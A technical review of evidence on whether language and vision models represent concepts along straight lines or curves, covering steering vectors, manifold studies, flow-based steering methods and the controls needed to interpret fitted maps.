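A steering vector that works is also weaker evidence of linearity than it looks, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance. Suppose a concept lies on a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, and an activation starts at (1, 0). Adding (0, 0.3) leaves it only 0.04 outside the circle, and the model may respond correctly. Adding (0, 2) leaves it 1.24 outside. The vector would seem to work in an experiment that used only small pushes, so the range of strengths tested matters as much as whether the vector worked.

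Successful steering also does not identify a unique direction for a concept. Braun's seven kinds of prompt produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions but steered about equally well on average.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares linear and nonlinear methods on the same task in OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls robots. Linear probes and linear steering were competitive with much more flexible nonlinear methods. However, the paper's definition of linear steering lets the direction depend on the robot's current state, so the result doesn't show that a single constant displacement would work across states.

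The choice of concepts also limits the evidence. Most of these experiments contrast two values, such as toxic and non-toxic. The average activations for two values always lie on a straight line, so a curve between them would go unnoticed. Latitude and release dates are better tests because they take many values. Even for these, an accurate linear probe doesn't rule out a curve such as the helix.

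## Evidence that concepts are represented on curves, and whether models use them

Researchers looking for curved concepts began with ones that take many values in a known order. In 2024, Engels and colleagues searched sparse dictionaries fit to activations for groups of related directions. One group represented the days of the week in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months. To test whether models use the circle, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "two days from Monday", erased the activation's other information about the day, and set its position on the circle to that of a different day. The models' answers moved towards that day.

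A circle still fits in a flat subspace, but it contradicts the constant displacement claim, because the vector from Monday to Tuesday differs from the vector from Thursday to Friday.

Modell and colleagues proposed a theory of such curves in 2025, calling them representation manifolds. If two values of a concept are a small distance d apart, suppose the cosine between their activations is about 1 − cd². After both activations are scaled to length 1, the straight distance between them is √(2 − 2cos), or about √(2c) times d. Adding up many small steps gives a curve whose length between any two values is proportional to their distance in the concept. Straight distances can't stay proportional, because two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. The evidence came from comparing distances for concepts such as calendar years, without any intervention. Scaling to length 1 also creates some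 curvature. For example, the points (1, t) lie on a straight line, but dividing each by its length moves them onto an arc.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a curve to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains. The activations for different counts lie along a winding curve in a few dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts farther apart than a straight line of the same overall extent would. Attention heads rotate this curve against a similar one for the line width, so that the two match best when the line is nearly full. Later in the model, the space left and the length of the next word lie along separate directions, and a flat boundary divides the words that fit from those that don't. Editing the subspace that holds the count changed the predicted line breaks.

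### Curves in activations and in outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues asked whether a curve in the activations has a counterpart in the model's output. Besides weekdays and months, they used letters of the alphabet and ages (if Alice is 7 and Bob is 5 years older, how old is Bob?). They took activations from layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and reduced them to 64 principal components. They then fitted a cubic spline, a curve made of smoothly joined pieces, that passes exactly through every average.

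They then fitted a second curve to the outputs, using the probability of each possible answer plus the combined probability of everything else. They first took the square root of each probability, which makes the straight-line distance between two outputs proportional to the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The weekday outputs also formed a loop. When the answer is Friday, the model puts most of its remaining probability on nearby days such as Thursday and Saturday.

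The first two rows of the table give the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve. The last two give the total deviation of the outputs from that curve when steering between pairs of values, so lower is better.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, distance along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation, straight distance | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
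| Straying, curved path | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Straying, straight path | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Four points that are each one unit from all the others, like the corners of a tetrahedron, can be joined into a chain in any order. Distances along the chain are 1, 2 or 3, while the straight distances are all 1. If the outputs had the same arrangement, distances along the two chains would correlate perfectly, although the points have no order. For letters and ages, the researchers supplied the order when they fitted the curves, so correlations near 1 were likely anyway. For weekdays and months, they read the order off the first two principal components, so those results are more informative. Even there, seven evenly spaced points on a perfect circle would give a correlation of 0.99 between straight distances and distances round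 the circle. The observed 0.89 therefore reflects bends beyond a simple circle, in the averages or in the spline between them.

To steer the model, the researchers replaced the activation with each of 50 points along a path and recorded the outputs. Along the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted steadily through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight path, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and in some cases unrelated words became more likely near the middle than any single value of the concept. Averaged over the four tasks, the outputs from the curved paths were 2.8 times closer to natural ones than those from the straight paths.

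Part of this advantage comes from how the paths were constructed. The spline passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model can be expected to answer Tuesday and Wednesday there, whereas the straight path used only its two endpoints. A path of straight segments joining each day's average to the next would have used the same averages as the spline without its smooth curvature, and might have done nearly as well. The result does show that Llama's later layers respond to the interior of the loop differently than they do to ordinary inputs.

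Another difference is that straight steering overwrote the whole activation, while curved steering overwrote only the 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. This can't explain the weekday result. The activations for the 49 weekday questions vary in at most 48 dimensions, so the 64 components cover all the variation and both methods overwrote it. The same is true of the 48 letter questions.

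Wurgaft and colleagues also tested structures that the model could not have learned in training. They randomly assigned ordinary nouns to the nodes of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a sequence of 2,048 words generated by walking between neighbouring nodes. The activations formed a curved sheet. Distances along this sheet correlated at 0.99 with distances along the corresponding sheet of outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. Steering along one axis of the sheet changed a word's row but hardly affected its column.

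An experiment with a video model of a car in a valley is partly circular, because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from the distances between activations. The images the model generated are better evidence. Along the straight path, the car was blurred or its position was ambiguous, while along the curve it drove smoothly up the hill.

### Working back from the output

Wurgaft and colleagues' most persuasive experiment works in the opposite direction, from outputs to activations. They chose a path along the output curve, such as from Thursday to Sunday through the days between, and searched for activations that would make the model produce those outputs. They started the search from the straight line between the average activations for the two endpoints and tried to match the outputs at 20 points, without using the curve fitted to the activations.

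The resulting paths bent towards that curve anyway. The researchers measured the fit with an R² that is 1 if every point of the path lies on the activation curve and decreases as the points get farther from it, relative to the path's own spread. The R² was 0.77 for weekdays (0.42 for the straight line), 0.75 for months (0.32), 0.78 for letters (0.23) and 0.47 for ages (0.24).

A plotted curve shows only where natural activations lie. The reverse search shows that the model's later layers respond to position along the curve, because a path had to bend to produce the right outputs. The path also had plenty of room to go elsewhere, since the search could vary 32 numbers at each point, and matching the probabilities of the seven days and the combined probability of everything else fixes only seven.

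But those 32 were the leading principal components of activations from the same questions, the directions in which natural activations vary most. The search could not find a very different path through the rest of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. The R² also counts only the directions in which the fitted curve extends, so deviating in any other direction doesn't lower it. For months, letters and ages, the researchers added a small penalty to keep the activation's length near that of the endpoints, because the search could otherwise find a shortcut through very long activations. Such shortcuts show that a path can produce the right behaviour without following the curve.

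The bend also depends on requiring the model to say the days in between. Most steering doesn't require this, since an engineer who wants the model to say Sunday instead of Thursday doesn't need it to say Friday on the way.

The choice of layer 28 is another limitation. The researchers chose a late layer so that the model would have finished working out the concept, but activations that close to the output may get their shape from the probabilities they are about to produce. The softmax result described earlier showed that the best steering path at the last layer can curve even when the concept has a perfect linear probe. Feucht and colleagues (2026) reported that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about weekdays and months, so the loop of seven days may contain the answer without being used to compute it.

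### A model that compares numbers along a line

Whether a model uses a curve may depend on the task. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. In layer 13, the activations for different numbers lie along a visible curve, and the researchers wanted to know how much of it the comparison requires.

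They used interchange interventions, which copy part of an activation from one run of the model into another. In one run, say, the numbers are 99 and 61. In the other they are 12 and 61, and the correct answer is 61. At the position of the first number, one replaces the activation x from the second run with

x′ = x + PPᵀ(x_clean − x)

where x_clean is the activation from the run with 99, and the columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the part to copy. If P is a single direction, only the activation's component along that direction changes.

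After the copy, Qwen answers 12. This looks odd, but it is the sign of success. The copied component makes the first number count as the larger one, and the model then gives the first number in the prompt, which is still 12. The researchers counted an intervention as successful only if it produced this answer. The table gives the success rates on 400 new examples, scored on the whole number that the model wrote:

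| What they copied | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation at that number, layer 13 | 0.3% | 11.5% |
| One direction at that number, layer 13 | 94% | 78.5% |
| A plane holding both numbers, layer 14 | 81% | 94% |

Using one direction worked far better than using the whole activation, which also carries digits that interfere with the answer. In one case the model wrote 59 instead of the correct 52, with the 9 coming from the 89 in the other run.

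Copying one component takes the activation off the curve, because it then combines the size of 99 with the other features of 12, which no single number does. Qwen's comparison still works. In the earlier helix example, leaving the curve did no harm if the later layers read only one coordinate, and this seems to be a real case of that.

Hindupur and colleagues also followed the computation through the next two layers. An attention head copies the first number's size to the position of the second, where the two sizes lie along nearly perpendicular directions (cosine −0.08) that span the plane in the table. Neurons in layer 14 then compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine these local results into an overall answer. By setting the plane's two coordinates by hand, the researchers could predictably change which number the model named. Given three numbers, the model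 again represented each number's size along its own direction.

The position along each direction follows roughly the logarithm of the number, so going from 15 to 25 takes a move about 4.6 times as large as going from 85 to 95. The result is therefore "linear" only in a limited sense, because it supports a one-dimensional representation of size but not the claim that displacement is constant.

The researchers acknowledge that they found most of the directions by training them to make the interchange succeed, and that a trained direction can exploit a shortcut the model doesn't normally use. One direction trained on only 16 examples worked on all of them but on just 69% of new ones. They therefore used 128 examples, and a second training run for the first number's direction gave almost the same vector (a cosine of 0.99). The neurons and the attention head they identified independently support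 the account. Still, the experiments show only that these directions are enough to change the answer. Qwen might also compute it in other ways, including ones that use the curve.

Hindupur and colleagues reconcile their finding with the earlier ones by distinguishing the shape of a representation from how a model uses it. The curve may reflect patterns in the training data, while a particular computation needs only a simpler structure within it. They limit their claim to concepts that can be placed on a number line, and accept that addition and tasks involving cyclic concepts may use more of the curve. Their explanation seems right to me only for the tasks examined so far, since comparing numbers requires only their size.

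A concept can also look curved because the model stores it in two straight pieces. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports this for the distance between a robot's gripper and its target. One set of directions holds distances above 15 cm and another holds shorter ones. As the gripper approaches the target, the activations trace an L. Erasing 32 of the long-range directions removed almost all the information about long distances but left short ones readable. The probes for the two ranges were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.04. The procedure did not create this corner, since it gave a cosine of 0.95 on artificial data that held distance along a single direction.

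### Personas

Personalities have no obvious order, unlike weekdays and numbers. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, gave three language models about 2,000 personas, such as a pediatrician who avoids conflict, and asked each persona 40 questions about how it would act. They averaged each persona's activations over the questions and subtracted the activations of a model with no persona. The resulting vectors vary in an estimated 15 to 23 dimensions.

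The distance between two personas along the supposed surface was estimated as the shortest route through links between nearest neighbours. Steps in directions where nearby personas vary little counted as longer. These distances predicted which of two personas behaves more like a third better than straight-line distances did. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were right 68.2% of the time, compared with 62.1% for straight-line distances. A flat measure that only rescales directions reached 64.3%, so about a third of the improvement needed no curvature.

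The researchers steered the model along a smoothed version of the route through the links. The table shows the results for the quarter of persona pairs whose routes departed most from a straight line. Coherence measures how similar the model's replies are to one another at each stop. The last column gives the share of steps in which personality scores moved in the right direction.

| Path in Llama-3.1-8B | Coherence | Steps in the right direction |
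|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Route through observed personas | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| The same route, smoothed | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Human raters also found the dialogues from the smoothed route more natural, rating them 3.82 out of 5 against 3.41. So the benefit for steering seems real. But nearly two thirds of the gain in coherence came from passing through observed personas, before any smoothing.

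The curvature itself was closer to an assumption, because a route through links is usually longer than a straight line even on a flat surface. For example, if four points lie at the corners of a square and the links run only along its sides, the route between opposite corners is 1.41 times the straight distance. Xu and colleagues treat ratios above 1.2 as the range where their method helps most, so this flat square would fall within that range.

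They checked whether uneven sampling explained their results. Professional personas had positive estimated curvature and fictional ones had negative. This difference remained among personas from equally crowded regions, so crowding is unlikely to be the cause. The difference doesn't show that either type lies on a curved surface, because the estimate depends on how neighbours cluster, and points in a flat cloud can cluster too.

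### Images with visible halfway states

Engels and colleagues described their weekday circles as "mostly discontinuous", since a model has little reason to represent anything between Monday and Tuesday. In images, however, hair can be halfway between straight and curly. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) used this continuity to test directly whether concepts are represented along straight lines in FLUX.1, a text-to-image model.

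For each concept they wrote five prompts in order, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, and generated all five images from the same random starting noise. They drew a line between the average activations for the first and last prompts and measured how far the middle three lay from it. The score is 0 for a point on the line and 1 for a displacement at right angles to it, corrected for sampling noise so that a perfectly straight concept would score 0. Every middle prompt scored above 0.4, and most scored above 0.7.

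The straight-line hypothesis could therefore have passed this test, but it failed for every concept. The paper may overstate the size of the failure. It takes a score of 0.7 to mean that at most 30% of the displacement lies along the line, but if the score is a ratio of lengths, the part along the line is still 71% as long as the whole displacement.

Something other than the concept can also move the averages off the line. If the word "teenage" changes a person's clothes and "middle-aged" changes the background, the averages will fall off the line even if age itself has a single direction. With five prompts, it is hard to distinguish a smooth curve from a line with a different side effect for each prompt.

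Butt and colleagues then fitted a one-dimensional curve to the five states and steered along it. On new images from the one-step version of FLUX.1, the curve left 47% of the variation in the model's own displacements unexplained, compared with 62% for the best line. With four steps, the figures were 45% and 49%. Steering along the curve gave wavy hair before curly hair, while steering along the straight direction tended to keep the original appearance and then switch abruptly. The curve's images were also closer to the model's images from ordinary prompts, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 28.6 instead of 47.9.

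Even so, much of each fitted curve was nearly straight. The share of its variation that no straight line could capture reached 25% for hair curliness and 14% for facial expression.

The researchers also fitted the curve to the first three states only and steered towards the last two. The curve again worked better than the straight direction, probably because it sets off in a better direction. Outside the range of the training data, every coordinate of the curve is a fixed multiple of the same function, so the path continues in a straight line and the result isn't evidence that the concept keeps bending.

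### From ordered concepts to abstract ones

Politeness, refusal and honesty lack most of the features that made these experiments possible. No single word reveals how polite an answer is in the way that the output "Tuesday" directly reveals where the model is on the weekday curve. Wurgaft and colleagues say that refusal, sycophancy and persuasion remain to be tested, and suggest that such concepts may combine several geometric structures or need a different description altogether. Their experiments also concern only the next word, while politeness can depend on a whole reply.

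One could use the method from the image experiments and write requests for five degrees of politeness. The wording problem would be worse, because a very polite answer differs from a blunt one in length, vocabulary and often content. Even if the five averages formed a curve, Qwen's comparisons show that the model might still read politeness along one direction.

Of the concepts in these studies, personas are the closest to an abstract concept, and they have the weakest evidence for curvature. Many of the concepts that FLAS steers, such as "numerical references or identifiers", are either present in a text or absent from it. They have no agreed series of intermediate values to draw a curve through.

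## What a fitted map can establish, and the controls it needs

For weekdays and ages, researchers could fit a curve to values whose order they already knew. For politeness or refusal, they may have only two sets of activations and a fitted map between them. Such a map can support several conclusions, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The two distributions differ by more than their means | The source still differs from the target after a shift by the difference in means |
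| An edit that depends on the activation beats the best fixed vector | Better steering than a fixed vector trained on the same loss |
| A nonlinear endpoint map beats the best affine one | Better results on held-out prompts, at equal capacity |
| States along the path lie where real activations lie | Scores like those of real activations under a model of their distribution |
| States along the path produce ordered intermediate behaviour | Outputs from injected states, compared with those from a straight path |
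| The model itself uses the curve | Effects on ordinary processing, through components that ordinary text activates |

The first three conclusions concern only the endpoint map, so they don't depend on the shape of the path. A stronger conclusion can also be true when a weaker one is false. For example, the source and target distributions for "one day later" are identical, but the model may still use the loop of weekdays.

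### More than a shift

One can test the first conclusion by adding the difference in means to the source activations and comparing the result with the target, using texts that were not used to compute the shift. Two finite samples always differ a little, so the distance needs a baseline. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of real activations from the same web text in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. The Fréchet distance between the sets was 0.22 for a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 2.60 for an eight-billion-parameter one. A distance well above such a baseline indicates a real difference, but that difference may come from the choice of texts. If the polite answers cover more topics than the rude ones, their activations will be more spread out even if politeness adds the same vector to every source activation.

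The second conclusion requires a comparison with the best fixed vector, which may not be the difference in means. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) trained small changes to a model's attention matrices. These changes shift the model's activations differently in different contexts. For each concept, they averaged the shifts and computed the cosine between that average and the difference in means. They point out that a low cosine doesn't rule out some other fixed direction.

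Edits can vary between tokens without the variation improving the steering. Suppose a method moves half the tokens by (1, 2) and the other half by (1, −2), and the later layers respond only to the first coordinate. The two displacements have a cosine of −0.6, yet giving every token their average, (1, 0), steers exactly as well. A simple control is therefore to replace every edit with the average edit, retune the strength and score the text again. If the score holds, the variation was unnecessary. If it falls, a fixed vector trained on the same loss might still match the original method, so that comparison is needed too. FLAS does not include it.

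### Control tasks and flexible maps

Published comparisons of nonlinear and affine edits don't yet settle the third conclusion. On concepts seen in training, Jin and colleagues report scores on Gemma-2-2B of 1.025 for FLAS and 0.509 for ReFT-r1, a learned affine edit. But ReFT-r1 fits a small edit for each concept, while FLAS trains one much larger network on about 16,000 concepts. *UniSteer* also uses one flow for all concepts and compares it with LoReFT, a low-rank affine edit fitted to the concepts under test. On AxBench, LoReFT scored higher than the flow on one of three models (0.42 against 0.36) and lower on the other two.

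The problem of capacity arose earlier in research on probes. A powerful probe can learn the answers from its training examples instead of reading them from the activations. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. A control task gives each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can do well only by memorising the labels. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

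The equivalent for a transport map is to pair each rude activation with the polite activation of a randomly chosen prompt, keep those pairs fixed, and fit the map again. Two maps have comparable capacity if they fit the random pairs equally well. If the nonlinear map then predicts the true partners of new activations better than the affine map, that favours a nonlinear effect in the model, while an advantage only on the training pairs favours memorisation. With 72 examples in 2,560 dimensions, even an affine map normally fits random pairs perfectly, so a good fit to the training pairs is uninformative.

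*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how far a flexible map can mislead. It examines causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements an algorithm by making parallel changes to the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables. The researcher trains an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses each activation in new coordinates, then assigns some of those coordinates to a variable of the algorithm. If the network implements the algorithm, copying the values of those coordinates from one run to another should change the network's output in the same way that changing the variable changes the algorithm's output.

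Most studies allow only linear alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any invertible map is allowed, one can align any algorithm for a task with any network that performs it, under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. Roughly, the activation then identifies the input, so the map can compute the algorithm's variable from it even if the network never computes that variable.

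In their experiments, the model had to name the recipient in sentences where one of two named people gives something to the other. A nonlinear map aligned an algorithm for this task with randomly initialised Pythia models with 100% accuracy, even though those models couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to that accuracy only with a fully trained model.

FLAS has a similar freedom because it inserts a trained network into the model and evaluates that network by the final text. The network may compute something the model never computes by itself.

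Testing the map on new kinds of input is a better response to this problem than allowing only linear maps. The linear restriction would avoid the problem, but a researcher who wants to know whether a concept is linear can't assume that it is. When Sutter and colleagues trained their alignment map on one set of names and tested it on another, it did badly on the new names. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts their theorem, but argues that a good explanation must also predict behaviour on new inputs. For example, if a child solves a puzzle about shapes and faces by judging whether two things are the same, they should also be able to solve it with arrows. Similarly, a researcher could fit a politeness map on requests and test it on apologies.

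FLAS passes a test of this kind, since it works on concepts absent from training. This is good evidence that it learned something general about how Gemma turns activations into text. But the test scores only the text, so it can't establish whether the path means anything.

An untrained model could also serve as a control for the path. If fitting the same flow to its activations gives paths that bend in the same way, the bend comes from the method or the input text. This control would work for flow matching but not for FLAS, which requires text that an untrained model can't write.

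### Refitting the flow

Before interpreting a path, one should check that it is stable. The procedure is to refit the flow with other seeds, couplings, losses and step counts, keep the versions that steer about equally well, and send the same activations through each. Let p and q be the halfway points of one activation's paths in two fits, and let m be the midpoint of the straight line between the first path's ends. A simple measure of disagreement is

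mean ‖p − q‖ / mean ‖p − m‖

A ratio near zero means the two fits bend in the same way, which suggests that the bend comes from structure in the activations or the model. A ratio around 1 or higher means the fits disagree by about as much as the path bends, or more, which suggests that the bend is an artefact. In the earlier translation example, comparing the fit on independent pairs with the fit on perfect pairs gives a ratio of 1, because the entire bend came from the coupling. Agreement between fits that differ only in their seed is weak evidence of structure, because they all use the same coupling and loss.

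Jin and colleagues refitted FLAS many times, varying the step count, starting weights, layer and model. Starting from random weights instead of Gemma's lowered the steering score from 1.015 to 0.968. Steering at layer 10 scored 1.044, steering at layer 15 scored 0.946, and a version for Qwen3-4B scored 0.960. The method is evidently robust, but these comparisons cover only the steering score, so they don't show whether the bend recurred. None of the steering papers discussed here reports how its paths change with the coupling, though Klein and colleagues measured this for image generation.

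### Changing the coordinates

Another control is to apply an invertible affine change to all the activations, refit the flow from scratch, and convert the new paths back to the original coordinates. If a bend disappears, it depended on those coordinates. Many common procedures depend on the choice of coordinates, including two that Yao and colleagues mention, penalising the squared size of a probe's weights and discarding all but the largest singular values.

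A bend that remains after every affine change does not necessarily come from the model. In the translation example, independent pairs produce such a bend.

To test whether the diversity penalty in FLAS causes the shared start and later turn, one could retrain FLAS with its shared direction shrunk before the penalty is computed. In the earlier example, two concepts needed the displacements (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which have a cosine of ½. Shrinking the first coordinate to a tenth lowers the cosine to about 0.01, so even straight paths have almost no penalty. If the retrained paths were straight, that would suggest the penalty causes the turn. If they still bent, some other cause would be more likely.

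### Planting a known shape

The most direct check on a method is to give it data whose geometry the researcher chose. For a known translation, one takes two separate samples of activations from ordinary text and adds the same vector to every activation in the second. Any bend that the method reports is then a false alarm. For a known circle, one picks two directions u and v and adds

r(cos θ · u + sin θ · v)

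to each activation, where θ is the concept's value. If the method reports a straight path between two values of θ, it has missed the circle. A bend on the circle and none on the translation would be a reason to trust the method's report on real activations.

Flow matching with independent pairs fails both tests in simple cases. It bends the paths of a translated Gaussian cloud, and it moves the centre of a tight cluster straight across a circle, for example from Monday to Thursday.

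To test FLAS this way, the researcher also has to replace the layers after the edit with a function whose structure is known, because the loss depends on those layers. The function could simply read each concept along a fixed direction. If FLAS still produced bent paths, they couldn't be evidence of curved concepts.

None of the steering papers discussed here reports checks with both a planted translation and a planted circle, although researchers have run similar checks on other methods. Chen and Levine's shifted grid of clusters was a planted translation, but they used it to study pairing errors and image quality. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* used artificial data with a single direction to check that its procedure hadn't created the corner it found in a robot's representation of distance.

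### Staying among natural activations

Judging whether a path stays where real activations lie requires a model of their distribution. Luo and colleagues trained one, the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), on a billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. GLP is a flow model that turns random noise into activations. For the one-billion-parameter Llama, samples from the largest GLP had a Fréchet distance of 0.53 from real activations, not far above the baseline of 0.22. The gap was wider for the eight-billion-parameter Llama, with a distance of 5.93 and a baseline of 2.60.

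GLP can also repair an edited activation by mixing it with an equal proportion of noise, then following the flow back in 20 steps. When Luo and colleagues did this to real activations, Llama's loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for reconstructions from a sparse dictionary. When they did it to steered activations, the text became more fluent at the same concept strength. This suggests that steering had pushed the activations away from natural ones and that GLP moved them back.

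One could check a path by repairing each state along it with GLP and measuring how far the state moves. If the states move about as far as real activations do, the path probably stays among natural activations. But GLP models one token at a time without its context, so a state could be natural for some text and still be wrong for the given prompt.

*UniSteer* partly accounts for context. It learns a flow from noise to activations for each layer and token position, given a description such as "Be helpful". To edit an activation, it follows the flow for the source description partway back towards noise, then follows the flow for the target description forward again.

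This route isn't a path between two concepts. Its intermediate states are partly noise, so they need not look like real activations. If the two descriptions are the same, an exact solver returns the activation to its starting point, yet the route still has a shape even though no concept has changed. One could get a path between concepts by varying how far back the edit goes and connecting the final activations.

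*UniSteer* also uses the flow to classify activations. For each candidate description, it runs the activation backwards and then forwards under that description, and measures the squared distance between the result and the original. It then chooses the description with the smallest distance. This distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with 80–85% accuracy. But an exact solver would return every activation to its starting point, whether or not the activation was natural, so the distance comes entirely from numerical error and is a poor test of naturalness.

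A better score is the probability density that such a flow implies. If running the flow backwards takes an activation a to the noise a₀, then

log p(a) = log p₀(a₀) − ∫₀¹ div v dt

where p₀ is the density of the noise and v is the velocity along the way. Even this needs care, because a high density doesn't make a state typical. In a standard Gaussian with 2,560 dimensions, most points are about 51 from the centre. The midpoint between two of them is only about 36 from the centre, where almost no points lie, yet the density there is about e^640 times higher. A path should therefore have scores in the same range as real activations, neither much lower nor much higher.

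The main experiments in *UniSteer* score the text and the classifications, but don't test whether the edited activations resemble real ones. The main experiments on FLAS don't include a density check either.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention, including one that adds a difference in means, move activations off their natural distribution. This isn't always harmful. If the next layer multiplies activations by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, adding v moves the activation without changing the layer's output. Qwen's number comparisons also kept working when activations were off the curve.

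### Replacing the path with its chord

The chord of a path is the straight line between its ends. To find out whether a bend matters, one keeps the endpoint F(h) that the flow gives each activation h, and replaces the path with

h + s(F(h) − h), with s running from 0 to 1

The two paths give the same output at s = 1, so the comparison has to use the states in between. This means injecting those states into the model, letting it continue, and recording both the text it produces and how natural the states are.

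If the curved path gives more natural states and a smoother change in behaviour than the chord, that is evidence that the bend reflects structure in the model. If the chord does equally well, the bend was unnecessary. Reflecting the curved path across the chord gives a third path that bends equally far the other way, which helps to separate the effect of the bend's direction from that of its size. If the reflected path does as well as the original, the direction of the bend isn't informative.

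A test of politeness should grade each reply separately. Halfway along the path, a model might write moderately polite replies, or rude replies half the time and very polite ones the other half. Both cases have the same average, but only the first is intermediate behaviour.

Wurgaft and colleagues ran the closest published test, comparing curved and straight paths, but their curve was a spline, not a learned flow. None of the papers on learned steering flows discussed here reports a chord replacement.

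Jin and colleagues come close to an injection test when they vary the flow time T in FLAS. If the solver is accurate, ending the flow earlier gives the same state as stopping partway along a longer path. The concept score rose steadily as T increased from 0.5 to 4, reaching 1.33 at T = 4. But training required text that expressed the concept at every flow time between 0.5 and 2, and moving activations further along a straight line often strengthens a concept too. Without a comparison with the chord, this result doesn't favour the curved path over a straight one.

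### Whether the model uses the curve

Even natural states and orderly outputs don't show that the model uses the curve when nobody is steering it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied interventions that produce the right answer through a part of the network that ordinary inputs never activate. They planted such pathways in four language models with up to seven billion parameters. One of their tasks was to choose between *he* and *she*.

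Each planted unit activates only when an intervention pushes the later layers' input further along a chosen direction than any test prompt does, so the units don't affect the model's ordinary answers to those prompts. By switching the units off, Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions depended on them.

They then tested whether distance from natural activations could identify these successes. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a success through a hidden pathway scores higher than a genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46. The hidden-pathway successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones, so a path could pass this kind of check and still work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

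Training makes the problem worse. Liu and Chen trained a direction to produce the other pronoun, and in models with the more detectable kinds of pathway, 81–100% of its successes came mainly from the planted units. FLAS also searches for whatever edit produces the desired text, so it may find such shortcuts if they exist. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut that share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, but also lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. A similar penalty could be added to a steering flow. If the bend then disappears while the text stays good, it was probably a shortcut.

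Liu and Chen's own test examines the later layers instead of the edited activation. It records each neuron's normal range in ordinary runs that give the same answer, then repeats the intervention with every neuron held within its range. If this weakens the answer, the answer depended on abnormal activity. The test had an AUROC of 0.82–1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. It also needs ordinary runs with the same answer, which are easy to collect for *he* and *she* but harder to define for politeness.

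Even if a curve passes this test, the model might ordinarily respond to only a single direction within it. Showing that the model uses the curve requires finding components that read it on ordinary text, as Gurnee and colleagues did for line lengths, and then moving the activation along the curve while holding its value along the best single direction fixed. If the model's ordinary answers change as the curve predicts, that is evidence that the model uses the curve, and if they don't change, the single direction is probably enough. Wurgaft and colleagues searched from outputs back to activations and found evidence that the model uses the weekday curve, but no comparable result exists for a path learned by a steering flow.

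Hidden pathways may be rare in practice. In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on a task about singular and plural verbs. When they barred the trained direction from using the most obvious signal, about 30% of successes relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. Both figures could be too low, because the same test detected at most 2.6% of the planted successes in which every neuron stayed within its range.
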